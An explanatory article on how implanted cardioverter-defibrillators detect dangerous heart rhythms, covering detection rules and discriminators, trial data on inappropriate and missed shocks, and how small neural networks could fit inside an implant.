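# Machine-Learned Arrhythmia Detection Inside Implanted Cardiac Devices: How It Works, How It Fails and What Evidence It Needs

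## What implanted cardiac devices do and where machine learning runs in them today

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device that detects dangerous fast heart rhythms and ends them with small pacing pulses or a high-voltage shock. Doctors implant it in people who have survived a cardiac arrest or are at high risk of one. It acts within seconds, without a doctor taking part in the decision to treat. Other implanted heart devices include pacemakers, which support a heart that beats too slowly, and monitors, which only record. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Simpson, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of implanted heart devices of all kinds placed each year in the United States at more than 300,000.

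The software that decides whether to treat has traditionally consisted of rules that engineers wrote, such as heart-rate limits. A learned detector instead gets its parameters from training, which fits a model, such as a neural network, to recordings that experts have labelled. Several medical products now use such models to classify heart rhythms, but far fewer use them to decide whether to deliver a shock.

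### Fast rhythms and the signal a device records

In a healthy beat, an electrical impulse starts in the heart's upper chambers, the atria. It crosses a narrow gateway, the atrioventricular node, and spreads through the lower chambers, the ventricles, which pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body.

In ventricular tachycardia (VT), a fast rhythm arises in the ventricles, often because an impulse circles around a scar from an old heart attack. How bad this is depends on the rate and on the state of the heart. Some people in VT can walk into a hospital, but others faint because their ventricles contract too often to fill. VT can turn into ventricular fibrillation (VF), in which many impulses travel chaotically through the muscle at once, the ventricles quiver, and blood stops moving. The person loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes unless a shock ends the VF.

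Supraventricular tachycardia (SVT) starts above the ventricles, and the ventricles beat fast only because they follow the atria. Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter are common forms. SVT is seldom deadly, but it can drive the ventricles at the same rate as VT. A ventricular rate of 180 beats per minute may come from VT, atrial fibrillation or exercise in a young patient, and a device that only counts ventricular beats cannot distinguish them. Fast rhythms from above the ventricles are the most common cause of inappropriate shocks, according to Simpson and colleagues.

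Implanted devices tell these rhythms apart using the electrogram, the heart's electrical signal as recorded by the device's own electrodes. An electrocardiogram (ECG) comes from electrodes on the skin and sums the activity of the whole heart. Two electrodes close together at the tip of a wire inside the heart mainly pick up the muscle next to them. Each beat appears as a sharp spike, which makes beats easy to count. A pair set farther apart records a broader wave, and its shape carries more information about where the beat began. Electrodes implanted outside the heart record a signal closer to an ECG. The same arrhythmia therefore looks different across device types, and a model that works on skin recordings may not work on electrograms.

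### The devices and their treatments

An ICD has a generator, which holds the battery, capacitors, sensing circuits and software. One or more insulated wires, called leads, usually connect the generator to the heart. In the standard design, a lead runs through a vein into the right ventricle. It carries small electrodes for sensing and pacing, and one or two coils that deliver the shock. Some patients have a second lead in the right atrium so the device can compare the rhythms of the upper and lower chambers.

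*Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024) dates the first human implant of an ICD to February 1980. That device weighed 280 grams and sat in the abdomen, and the surgeon had to open the chest to fix an electrode patch to the heart. It could recognise and treat only VF. Systems with all their leads in the veins arrived in 1988, and by the early 1990s ICDs offered pacing therapy and better algorithms for telling fast rhythms apart. Detection became harder as treatments were added. VF is relatively easy to recognise by its speed and disorder, but much of the difficulty comes from distinguishing VT from SVT, which a device that also treats VT must do.

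Pacing therapy, or anti-tachycardia pacing, works because in many VTs an impulse travels repeatedly around a circuit. The device sends a short train of pulses slightly faster than the arrhythmia. If a pulse enters the circuit at the right moment, it activates tissue just ahead of the circulating impulse, which then reaches muscle that cannot yet respond and dies out. The patient may feel little or nothing. VF has no single circuit to interrupt, so it needs a shock, which activates most of the heart muscle at once and lets an orderly rhythm resume. A shock can also end VT when pacing fails.

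Leads inside the heart and veins can break or become infected, so manufacturers have developed ICDs with the lead elsewhere. A subcutaneous ICD has its lead under the skin of the chest. It can deliver a shock but cannot provide anti-tachycardia pacing by itself. An extravascular ICD has its lead under the breastbone, nearer the heart. Medtronic (2023) announced US approval of its extravascular ICD, the Aurora EV-ICD. A news report, *Medtronic's Implantable Defibrillator System Gains NMPA Approval in China*, lists anti-tachycardia pacing among the system's functions.

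Implanted monitors are much simpler and cannot deliver treatment. A small unit under the skin, without leads into the heart, records suspicious rhythms and sends them to a clinic.

For people who have already survived a dangerous ventricular arrhythmia, the case for an ICD is strong. A pooled analysis of three trials found 28% fewer deaths with an ICD than with drug treatment (summarised in Leong et al.). The benefit is less uniform when doctors implant the device as a precaution. In SCD-HeFT, a trial of 2,521 people with heart failure, ICDs cut deaths by 23% over five years compared with placebo. The later DANISH trial, of 1,116 people whose heart failure did not come from coronary disease, found no significant difference in overall deaths. Arrhythmic deaths fell by 3 percentage points, while the risk of device infection was 1.5%. Many people with weak hearts never have a life-threatening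 arrhythmia for an ICD to treat, but the device can still shock them by mistake.

### Two errors and no safe state

A detector can fail to recognise a dangerous ventricular rhythm, or recognise it too late. Both are called missed arrhythmias, and if the rhythm is VF, the patient will probably die. The detector can also mistake a harmless rhythm or electrical noise for a dangerous rhythm, which may cause an inappropriate shock, often while the patient is fully awake.

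The shock hurts, and a shock triggered by a false alarm can, in rare cases, cause the emergency that the device is meant to treat. Innolitics' *Jewel Patch Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (P-WCD)* reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) safety summary for the Jewel, a defibrillator worn on the skin. The summary's list of potential harms includes death from an undetected arrhythmia and inappropriate shocks that cause abnormal rhythms, some of them fatal.

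It is harder to establish how much inappropriate shocks add to mortality. Simpson and colleagues cite several studies in which patients who received them died more often, with a risk that rose with the number of shocks. The shock itself may injure the heart. But atrial fibrillation and worsening heart failure can both trigger inappropriate shocks and shorten life on their own, so the correlation would appear even if shocks did no lasting damage. Appropriate shocks are associated with even higher mortality, which suggests that much of the risk comes from the disease. Inappropriate shocks are still unacceptable, but a better detector might not prevent all the excess deaths in these studies.

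Because missed and unnecessary treatment both cause harm, an ICD has no safe state to fall back on, unlike many machines, such as a railway signal that turns red and stops the trains when it is faulty. If an ICD stops treating whenever its software reports a fault, a patient who goes into VF at that moment dies. If it treats every uncertain rhythm, it shocks people who are awake and well. Waiting for more data is also dangerous, because it prolongs the time a patient in VF goes without blood flow. When clinicians switch off an ICD's therapies during some operations, they keep an external defibrillator at hand for safety, but patients at home usually have no such backup.

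The type of device determines what must happen when a learned detector abstains, meaning that it declines to classify a signal because its confidence is low. In an implanted monitor, abstaining has little consequence because the recording goes to a person, who looks at it later. In an ICD, another rule must immediately decide whether to treat. The patient's safety then depends on how well that rule handles the signals that the model could not classify confidently.

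### Measuring a detector's accuracy

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 episodes of fast rhythm, of which 100 are dangerous. The numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Detector's output | Dangerous rhythm | Harmless rhythm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treat | 98 | 45 | 143 |
| Leave alone | 2 | 855 | 857 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous rhythms that the detector flags, here 98 of 100, or 98%. Specificity is the share of harmless rhythms that it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged rhythms that are dangerous, here 98 of 143, or about 69%.

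PPV behaves differently from the other two measures, because it depends on how common dangerous rhythms are. If *p* is the dangerous share of all episodes, then

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If the same detector judges 10,000 episodes that include the same 100 dangerous ones, it still catches 98. But it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless episodes, which adds 495 false detections and lowers PPV to 98 / 593, about 17%. A test set in which half the recordings show VF can therefore make a detector look far more trustworthy than it would be in patients who seldom have VF. A high PPV also doesn't prove that a detector is safe, because PPV doesn't count missed arrhythmias, such as the two in the table.

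Designers can usually make a detector miss less VF by lowering the threshold at which it treats, but the device will then deliver more inappropriate shocks. Missing VF is much worse than delivering a single painful shock, so designers have good reason to lean towards treatment.

### Where learned models run today

The machine-learning models closest to everyday use with cardiac implants mostly run outside the body. The FDA's public catalogue of products authorised for sale in the United States, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes Medtronic's LINQ II implanted monitor with a classification system called AccuRhythm AI, and Abbott's Assert-IQ monitor with the company's Merlin.net remote-monitoring network. It also lists IM007, software from the French company Implicity that analyses recordings from implanted monitors. When a model runs on a cloud server, the implant selects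 and transmits a recording, and the model then filters out false alerts before clinicians see them. An error by the model can hide an important recording or waste a clinician's time, but it cannot make the implant deliver a shock.

Learned models have come closer to deciding when to shock in external defibrillators than in implanted ones. *Role of artificial intelligence in defibrillators* (Brown, Conway and colleagues, 2022) reviewed work on automated external defibrillators, the public devices that bystanders use on a person who has collapsed. Researchers had reported high accuracy, but they had tested the algorithms on computers rather than in simulations of the devices, whose limited processing power made neural networks hard to embed. Later that year the FDA approved Avive's automated external defibrillator. The device is now in the FDA's AI catalogue, but the entry does not specify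 what the AI does.

The Jewel is a clearer case because, according to its safety summary, a machine-learning model detects VT and VF. FDA approved the device in April 2025 for adults at risk of sudden cardiac arrest who cannot have an implanted defibrillator or refuse one. When the model classifies several ECG segments in a row as shockable, an alarm starts, and the patient can hold off the shock by pressing a button, which ICDs do not have. The button is a valuable check on the model because a person in VF is unconscious and cannot respond.

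No ICD appears in FDA's catalogue among decisions up to 29 September 2025. The catalogue had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), so this finding may not hold for later decisions.

It is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because FDA warns that the catalogue is not comprehensive and that it finds products mainly through AI-related terms in their public summaries. The Jewel is missing even though its summary contains such terms. One possible reason is that products whose summaries come out late have to wait for a later update. A more serious limitation is that companies write most of these summaries themselves. In an earlier version of the catalogue, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), FDA acknowledged that the summaries may leave out AI methods and omit most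 of what a full application contains. A manufacturer could therefore use a learned component in an ICD without the public record showing it.

China, where domestic ICDs are only now reaching the market, offers no counterexample so far. *China's Singular Medical completes domestic ICD trial* (2023) describes a single-chamber device with several levels of therapy and Bluetooth telemetry. MicroPort (2024) announced approval of its PLATINIUM models, the first ICDs manufactured in China to be approved. In February 2026 a newer MicroPort device, TILEN/EYLEN, was a candidate for the regulator's special review of innovative products. Bulletin Express' *MicroPort CardioFlow Medtech (2160) Secures NMPA Green Path for TILEN/EYLEN ICD* lists an automatic MRI function and remote follow-up as key features. These selling points reveal little about how any of the devices detects VF.

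On this evidence, no ICD on the market has been publicly identified as using a learned model to decide whether to shock, though one may exist. The line between learned models and hand-written rules is also blurred, because engineers tune hand-written rules on databases of recorded arrhythmias, and a company need not call the result machine learning. Public documents can also leave out details of how an algorithm works. The Jewel's summary describes the device's algorithm as proprietary, and the description of how it detects arrhythmias omits the exact length of a segment and the number of consecutive segments that triggers the alarm.

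## How current defibrillators decide to treat, and how often they are wrong

An ICD decides whether to treat mainly from the timing of heartbeats. It detects beats in the electrogram, measures the gaps between them in milliseconds (ms), and prepares to treat when enough of the recent gaps are short. It then applies other rules to check for signs that the rhythm is harmless. Every manufacturer has its own version of these steps, and some patients have probably died because of the differences. Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe their own company's version, from the electrode to the shock, in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*.

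### From voltage to beats

A normal beat reaches the device as a spike of several millivolts (mV). The device amplifies the signal, filters it and flips negative swings upwards so that only their size matters. One purpose of the filter is to suppress the T wave, a slower wave that follows each beat as the muscle recovers. The device registers a beat whenever the processed signal crosses a sensing threshold. It then ignores signals from the right ventricle for 135 ms so that it doesn't count the same beat twice.

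ICDs use a detection threshold that changes between beats. It starts high after each beat, at a level that depends on the height of that beat, and falls towards a programmed minimum until the next one. In Boston Scientific's devices, the standard minimum for the right ventricle is 0.6 mV. A fixed threshold would not work because the waves of VF are often much smaller than normal beats, and a threshold low enough to detect them would also detect what is left of the T waves.

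This works well when the beats are about the same size. In VF, a tall wave can raise the threshold just before several low ones, which the device then misses (undersensing). In the opposite error, oversensing, the device counts each T wave as a beat and so calculates twice the true heart rate. A broken lead can also produce false beats.

### Zones and counters

A gap of 300 ms between beats means 200 beats per minute, since a minute has 60,000 ms. The doctor who programs the device divides the fast rates into zones, each with its own treatment. With two zones, Boston Scientific's standard settings start the VT zone at 160 beats per minute (375 ms) and the VF zone at 200 (300 ms). Doctors can also set a monitor zone, where the device records a rhythm without treating it.

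One extra beat can cause a single short interval, so the device keeps a window of the latest ten intervals for each zone. When eight of the ten are short enough, a timer starts. It keeps running while at least six of the latest ten are short, and resets to zero if fewer are. When the timer runs out, the device moves on towards treatment if the latest interval is also in the zone.

Other manufacturers count differently. Medtronic's devices often require 30 of the latest 40 intervals to be short before they detect VF. In the VT zone they require an unbroken run of short intervals, so one long interval resets the count to zero. Long counts are now common. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* describes one hospital's standard settings for people who received an ICD as a precaution. At rates above 200 beats per minute, those settings required 30 of 40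 intervals to be short, which takes about nine seconds.

This example applies Boston Scientific's rules to invented intervals. The timers are 1 second in the VF zone and 2.5 seconds in the VT zone.

| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VF (ms) | 210 | 190 | 240 | 205 | 420 | 220 | 180 | 230 | 610 | 200 |
| Atrial fibrillation (ms) | 340 | 365 | 310 | 355 | 325 | 370 | 335 | 360 | 315 | 350 |

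In the VF row, the 420 and 610 ms intervals are errors. The device missed some low waves, so each of these intervals combines two or three real ones. Eight of the ten intervals are still below 300 ms, and the VF timer starts at the tenth, 2.7 seconds after the VF began. If the signal gets no worse, the device starts preparing a shock about a second later. But if the device misses more waves, so that five of the latest ten intervals are long, the timer resets to zero while the patient is still in VF.

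In the second row, the atria are fibrillating and driving the ventricles at about 175 beats per minute. No interval is below 300 ms, so the VF window stays empty, but all are below 375 ms, so the VT window fills at the eighth interval. The VT timer runs out 5.3 seconds after the fast rhythm began. A device that used rate alone would then treat a rhythm that is not dangerous.

### Discriminators and the time-out

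Before it treats, the device applies its discriminators, one of which checks how the rhythm began. The heart speeds up gradually during exercise, but VT usually starts abruptly, so a gradual start counts against treatment.

Another discriminator measures regularity. VT tends to be regular, while atrial fibrillation drives the ventricles irregularly. In the example, successive intervals differ by 38 ms on average. Boston Scientific's usual limit for a device with one lead is 30 ms, so the device would hold back treatment. (Its actual calculation uses a weighted average.)

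The device also uses the shape of each beat to distinguish SVT from VT. Beats in SVT usually keep their normal shape because the impulse takes its normal route through the ventricles, while beats in VT usually look different. The device compares each beat with a stored template and, at the standard setting, requires a 94% match before it classifies the rhythm as SVT. Raising this threshold makes the device less likely to mistake VT for SVT but more likely to treat SVT.

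A device with a lead in the atrium can also compare the two chambers. If the ventricles are beating faster than the atria, the rhythm almost certainly comes from the ventricles, and Boston Scientific's device treats it whatever the other discriminators show. MicroPort's PARAD algorithm also uses both atrial and ventricular signals (*Tech Corner*, 2018). The extra lead may not make much difference in practice. In *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection*, 3.2% of patients whose devices used only ventricular signals received inappropriate treatment over a median of 2.4 years, compared with 4.4% of those whose devices used both. The difference was not statistically significant.

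Boston Scientific's devices treat a fast rhythm by default unless the discriminators show that they should not. If a device has no template, it assumes that the beats do not match. Doctors can also set the device to start a timer when a discriminator blocks treatment. If the heart rate is still in the zone when the timer runs out, the device treats anyway, so VT that it mistook for SVT is treated late rather than not at all. But a long episode of harmless SVT will also trigger treatment, so some doctors turn the timer off. A similar timer could limit the errors of a learned model.

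It is hard to know how often discriminators block treatment for real VT. In *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, Monkhouse and colleagues contrast two studies of Wavelet, Medtronic's beat-shape discriminator. One reviewed 2,235 episodes from single-lead devices and found a sensitivity of 98.6%. The other used signals from an atrial lead to establish which rhythms were VT, and found a sensitivity of 90%. Most such studies also rely on recordings from people who survived, so they leave out fatal errors.

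### Charging and the last check

A battery cannot deliver a defibrillation shock directly, so the device first charges its capacitors, which can take eight or nine seconds. If doctors have programmed the shock as committed, the device delivers it even if the arrhythmia stops during charging. Otherwise, the device checks the rhythm again, a step called reconfirmation, and cancels the shock if the arrhythmia has stopped.

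*Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 62-year-old man whose device got several of these steps wrong. He had atrial fibrillation, and his ventricles began to beat at intervals of 270 to 289 ms. The device's VF zone started at 300 ms and required only 12 intervals. His doctors had switched on the discriminators only in the monitor zone, where the device gave no treatment, so nothing checked whether the rhythm was VF. The fast rhythm stopped by itself while the capacitors were charging, but the device still delivered a 36-joule shock.

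### How often ICDs shock by mistake

In MADIT II, an early trial of precautionary ICDs, atrial fibrillation and other SVTs caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. Better discriminators might prevent some of these shocks, but researchers also tried making the device wait longer before treating and treat only faster rhythms.

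PREPARE, one of the first studies of this approach, followed 700 patients whose devices waited longer and tried pacing before shocking many fast VTs. It had no randomised control group. *Shocks Ventricular Arrhythmias In Patients With ICD* explains that the investigators compared their patients with people from two earlier trials. In the first year, 9% of the PREPARE patients received a shock, compared with 17% of the controls. These figures include appropriate shocks, so they do not show how far inappropriate ones fell.

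MADIT-RIT provided stronger evidence by randomly assigning 1,500 people with precautionary ICDs to one of three sets of device instructions. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) summarises the instructions, and Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2012) reports the results.

| Group | Patients | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 and above | Inappropriate treatment | Risk of death |
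|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | Treat after 2.5 s | After 1 s | After 1 s | Reference | Reference |
| High rate | 500 | Record only | After 2.5 s | After 2.5 s | 79% lower | 55% lower |
| Long delay | 486 | Treat after 60 s | After 12 s | After 2.5 s | 76% lower | 44% lower (not significant) |

Treatment here means pacing as well as shocks. The fall in deaths is less certain than the fall in inappropriate treatment. For the long-delay group, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 70% reduction in deaths to a 2% increase, according to BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013). Patients in the two new groups were no more likely to faint than the others, which suggests that waiting did them little harm. Boston Scientific paid for the trial and made all the devices.

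Waiting works largely because many ventricular arrhythmias stop by themselves. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reviews this evidence, including ADVANCE III, a trial in which a longer detection period cut ICD treatments by 37%. It also describes a registry of 781 Europeans with wearable defibrillators, in which patients used the response buttons to hold off 47 treatments. About half of these episodes were sustained VT, in 12 people who were all well enough to press a button.

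With newer devices and settings, inappropriate shocks have become uncommon in adults with a lead inside the heart. *Sensing and detection performance of the novel, small-diameter OmniaSecure defibrillation lead* (Sanders, Mason and colleagues, 2025) followed 643 patients and found an inappropriate shock rate of 2.7% at one year and 3.8% at two. *Arrhythmic episodes in patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator*, a smaller Swiss study in routine practice, found that 5 of 196 patients (2.6%) received an inappropriate shock over an average of 28 months. Neither study had a control group.

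Children receive inappropriate shocks more often than adults, partly because exercise can push their heart rates very high. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a study covering 14 years, 22% of patients received inappropriate shocks. The number fell markedly after doctors raised the rate limits and lengthened the detection time in 2013 and 2014.

Subcutaneous ICDs record from farther away from the heart and pick up signals from more than the nearby heart muscle, so oversensing is a greater concern. In a trial that followed 1,111 people with these devices for 18 months, 95.9% had no inappropriate shock. The investigators had set a target of 91.6%, based on people with ordinary ICDs in MADIT-RIT.

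The extravascular ICD, whose lead sits under the breastbone, did less well in the study Medtronic ran to support its approval. In that study, 299 people received the device, and 10.2% had received an inappropriate shock by one year, according to a 2023 report in MassDevice, a trade news site. Over an average of 17 months, 35 patients received at least one inappropriate shock, while 19 had an arrhythmia that the device treated correctly.

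One problem is the P wave, the signal that the atria produce just before each beat. If the device counts it as a ventricular beat, an error called P-wave oversensing, the measured rate doubles. A Medtronic algorithm designed to prevent this cut false detections from P waves by 57% in the study's recordings. Inappropriate shocks would not necessarily fall by the same amount, because they have other causes too. Lead position probably matters a great deal. Sanders and colleagues, whose lead was inside the heart, had trained doctors to look for P-wave oversensing. They found it in about 20 of the 643 patients, and it caused no inappropriate shocks.

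### Dangerous rhythms that working devices missed

Patients can report an unnecessary shock, but a death from untreated VF can go unrecognized because nobody reads the device's memory after most deaths. Zian Tseng, a cardiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in a statement from UCSF (2015) that coroners often miss device problems because they don't routinely check for them.

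Over 35 months, Tseng's team investigated sudden deaths in San Francisco with full autopsies and read the data from any implanted heart device. Eight of the dead had an ICD, and seven of these had died of VT or VF (Medical Xpress, 2015). Five of the ICDs had undersensed VF, and another had missed VT because of its settings. The study can't be used to estimate how often ICDs fail, because it left out everyone whose ICD had saved them. But it suggests that when someone with an ICD dies suddenly, a missed arrhythmia is a likely explanation.

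Later studies had similar findings, although their samples are small and the people whose devices were available may not be typical. Monkhouse and colleagues cite a reanalysis of MADIT-CRT, a trial with 1,820 participants. Investigators had read out the devices of 24 people who died suddenly. Six of the devices had responded badly to a ventricular arrhythmia, four by failing to shock and two by pacing in a way that caused a fatal arrhythmia.

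Doctors can easily overlook the problem. In 2020, staff at Monkhouse's own hospital reviewed 849 patients and found no undetected ventricular arrhythmias. They later found six patients who had died without the shocks they needed, and they found them only because the devices happened to send their data after death.

*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) explains in detail how ICDs with no fault failed to treat VF in time in ten cases. Five patients died, four needed an external defibrillator, and one received a late shock from the ICD. At the two hospitals that tracked all deaths, untreated VF accounted for 5 of the 47 deaths among people with ICDs.

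One of the dead was a 66-year-old man with a device from St. Jude Medical. It detected his VF and charged its capacitors, but it had missed many low-amplitude waves, so some of the intervals it measured were falsely long. Five long intervals met its criterion for the end of VF, and it cancelled the shock. The fifth was 332 ms, which the device counted as normal because his doctors had set the VT limit at 315 ms. With the 333 ms limit tested in a trial of St. Jude's devices, it would not have counted that interval as normal and would have delivered the shock.

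In another patient, the discriminators blocked treatment. A 75-year-old man with a Biotronik device went into VT, but the device measured a 19% jump in rate at the start and its onset rule required 20%, so it classified the rhythm as SVT. Thirteen minutes later he was in VF. Because the device missed some of the waves, it measured an average interval of 276 ms, which put him in a VT zone instead of the VF zone. There it applied its regularity rule, the same kind of rule that correctly held back treatment in the atrial fibrillation example. It found the rhythm irregular, as VF always is, and classified it as SVT again.

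Doctors had deliberately caused VF in eight of the ten patients at implantation to test their devices. All eight devices detected it with the same settings that later failed. VF varies widely, even within one patient, and a short test in a clinic cannot cover the forms it may take after prolonged untreated VT.

Devices also differ in how well they sense VF. Lee, Salazar and Tseng (2021), in *Cardiac arrhythmia spot light*, describe a rare direct comparison in a 52-year-old woman. With her existing leads and a new Boston Scientific generator, the device missed VF and tried to pace her heart instead, and doctors had to rescue her with an external shock. A more sensitive setting did not solve the problem. The doctors then connected a Medtronic generator to the same leads, and it detected VF even at its least sensitive setting. Boston Scientific examined its generator and concluded that it had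 worked as designed.

The moving threshold may explain the difference. In both companies' devices it starts at 75% of the height of the last beat, but Medtronic limits it to eight times the programmed minimum. After a 10 mV wave, Boston Scientific's threshold would start at 7.5 mV. Medtronic's, with its standard minimum of 0.3 mV, would start at 2.4 mV, so the Medtronic device is less likely to miss a low wave that follows. However, this evidence comes from a single patient, and the settings the doctors compared were not identical.

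### The price of waiting

The settings that prevent unnecessary treatment can also contribute to missed arrhythmias. With a higher rate limit, the device does not respond to slower VT, which may later turn into VF, and a few missed waves are more likely to push the measured rate below the limit. A longer count leaves more time for such errors to add up. Meanwhile, the heart is short of oxygen and the waves of VF shrink, which makes detection even harder.

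In one case that Thøgersen and colleagues describe, a 62-year-old man had VT that hovered around his device's limit of 300 ms. Over 46 minutes the device recorded several short episodes but never counted enough fast beats to treat. The VT turned into VF, and he died. With a limit of 330 ms, which trials had tested in Medtronic's devices, he would have received treatment early on.

His doctors had followed the guidelines. The *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) describes an international agreement with 32 recommendations for programming ICDs and an appendix of settings for each manufacturer. The general recommendations allowed limits of up to 200 beats per minute for any ICD. But at the time of Thøgersen's study, only Boston Scientific's devices had been tested in a trial with a limit that high. Those devices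 tolerate four long intervals in ten, while Medtronic's VF counter tolerates only one in four, so a limit that is safe in a Boston Scientific device may not be safe in a Medtronic one.

These cases do not show that waiting is a mistake. Thøgersen and colleagues point out that trials reported no deaths from untreated VT or VF among 6,414 patients given restrictive settings tested for their own devices. They still support the guidelines, but recommend settings tested on the same manufacturer's devices. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 people whose ICDs treated only rates above 220 beats per minute. Few had symptoms from untreated slower arrhythmias, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the settings. On present evidence, most people with precautionary ICDs are better off with a device that waits longer before treating, though a small number will die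 because of the delay.

### A second channel to catch missed VF

Abbott, which bought St. Jude Medical in 2017, has tried to reduce this risk without giving up restrictive settings. The device normally counts beats from the tip of the lead. Abbott's VF Therapy Assurance algorithm also checks a wider signal, recorded between the shock coil and the generator's case, for signs that the device may be missing waves.

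During a possible fast rhythm, the algorithm checks for waves below 0.6 mV or a gap of more than two seconds. Two low waves in a row or one such gap can trigger it, while waves above 1 mV reset the count of low waves. It acts on these signs at set points, such as when the normal counter has just filled or when 45 intervals have passed without filling it. It checks again if a fast rhythm returns soon after the device has marked an episode as over.

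*Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024) lists the changes that occur when the algorithm is active. The device merges its zones into one and sets the interval limit 100 ms longer than that of the slowest treated zone, up to a maximum of 400 ms. It needs only six short intervals to detect VF, and seven long ones instead of five to declare an episode over. It also skips most pacing and delivers a shock directly. The algorithm can therefore add a shock or speed one up, but it cannot prevent one.

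Wilkoff, Sterns and colleagues (2021), in *Novel ventricular tachyarrhythmia detection enhancement detects undertreated life-threatening arrhythmias*, tested the algorithm in a simulation. They ran 564,353 recorded episodes from 20,000 Abbott devices twice, once with the algorithm on and once with it off. In 105 recordings, from 67 devices, the algorithm added a shock or brought one forward by at least 30 seconds. Doctors reviewed these recordings and judged that 86 showed a real ventricular arrhythmia and 19 did not. Of the 20,000 devices, 53 would have given a new or earlier appropriate shock, and 14 would have given an inappropriate one.

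The benefit is more important than these small numbers suggest, because in 49 recordings the rhythm needed a shock that the ordinary rules would never have given. But the simulation can miss arrhythmias, because a device stores a recording only when it detects something unusual. The 66-year-old man's device stored nothing more after it cancelled his shock, although he was still in VF. The simulation also cannot show whether the extra shocks would have worked. Four of the nine authors were Abbott employees.

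*A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* (Matsumoto, Shimeno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 58-year-old woman whose ICD had misclassified atrial fibrillation as VF. To prevent inappropriate shocks, her doctors reduced the number of long intervals that would end an episode from five to three. When she later had real VF, the first shock failed, and the device missed so many waves that it classified the VF as over. VF Therapy Assurance corrected the error, and the device delivered a second shock, which saved her. The doctors later determined that the device would have made the same error with the old setting, so their change did not cause it.

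### Has ICD detection stood still for decades?

Some researchers who propose learned detectors claim that ICDs have detected arrhythmias the same way for decades, which is partly true. Modern ICDs still compare the intervals between beats with a rate limit, and their discriminators go back to the 1990s. Zanker and colleagues write that the design concept of Boston Scientific's ICDs has not changed since the devices made by its forerunner, Cardiac Pacemakers Inc.

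The claim is not literally true, though. Leong and colleagues note in their history that the first ICDs were not programmable. Newer algorithms check a second signal for noise or missed waves, and the extravascular ICD needed its own way to avoid counting P waves as ventricular beats. The settings have changed even more. Most of the improvement in MADIT-RIT came from programming existing devices to wait longer before treating or to ignore slower rhythms, which required no new detection algorithm.

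A learned detector that gives fewer inappropriate shocks than an ICD with the conventional settings of 2012 may have achieved no more than a doctor can by changing a few settings. A fair comparison would use a current device with settings tested for that manufacturer's devices, with which fewer than 3% of patients may receive an inappropriate shock in the first year. It would also have to include recordings of VF that such devices miss, and few of these exist.

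## Running a neural network within an implant's memory, time and battery

An ICD has to run for years on one small battery, and its processor has far less memory than a phone's, so a learned detector has to fit within those limits. Researchers have built networks small enough that memory and computing time are no longer serious obstacles. The battery can also power such a network if the network is off most of the time, but the device then needs a separate mechanism to switch it on when needed.

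### What goes into the device

Designers train a network on ordinary computers. The implant then receives only the network's parameters, which are a list of numbers, and a short program that applies them to a fixed-length window of the electrogram.

The network that won the 2022 TinyML Design Contest is a good example because it is very small. TinyML is machine learning on microcontrollers, which are cheap single-chip computers. The contest asked for programs that detect dangerous ventricular rhythms. *TinyML Design Contest for Life-Threatening Ventricular Arrhythmia Detection* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the winning network's layers, which determine its size.

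The input is five seconds of electrogram at 250 samples per second, or 1,250 numbers. The first layer is a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a filter of 85 weights along the signal. At each position, the program multiplies 85 samples by the 85 weights and adds up the products. If *x* stands for the samples, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant called the bias, the output at position *j* is

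y_j = f(b + w_0 · x_(32j) + w_1 · x_(32j+1) + … + w_84 · x_(32j+84)).

The function *f* is a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The filter moves 32 samples at a time, so it fits into the window at 37 positions. It covers 0.34 seconds, slightly more than the gap between beats at 200 beats per minute, so it can respond to the shape of a whole beat.

The network has three such filters, which together produce 111 outputs. In the dense layers that follow, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. These layers reduce the 111 numbers to 20, then to 10, and finally to two scores, one for "dangerous" and one for "harmless". The network's output is the label with the higher score. The counts below assume two output units and no padding at the ends of the window.

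| Layer | Outputs | Parameters | Multiplications |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolution | 3 × 37 = 111 | 3 × 85 + 3 = 258 | 111 × 85 = 9,435 |
| First dense layer | 20 | 111 × 20 + 20 = 2,240 | 2,220 |
| Second dense layer | 10 | 20 × 10 + 10 = 210 | 200 |
| Output | 2 | 10 × 2 + 2 = 22 | 20 |
| Total | | 2,730 | 11,875 |

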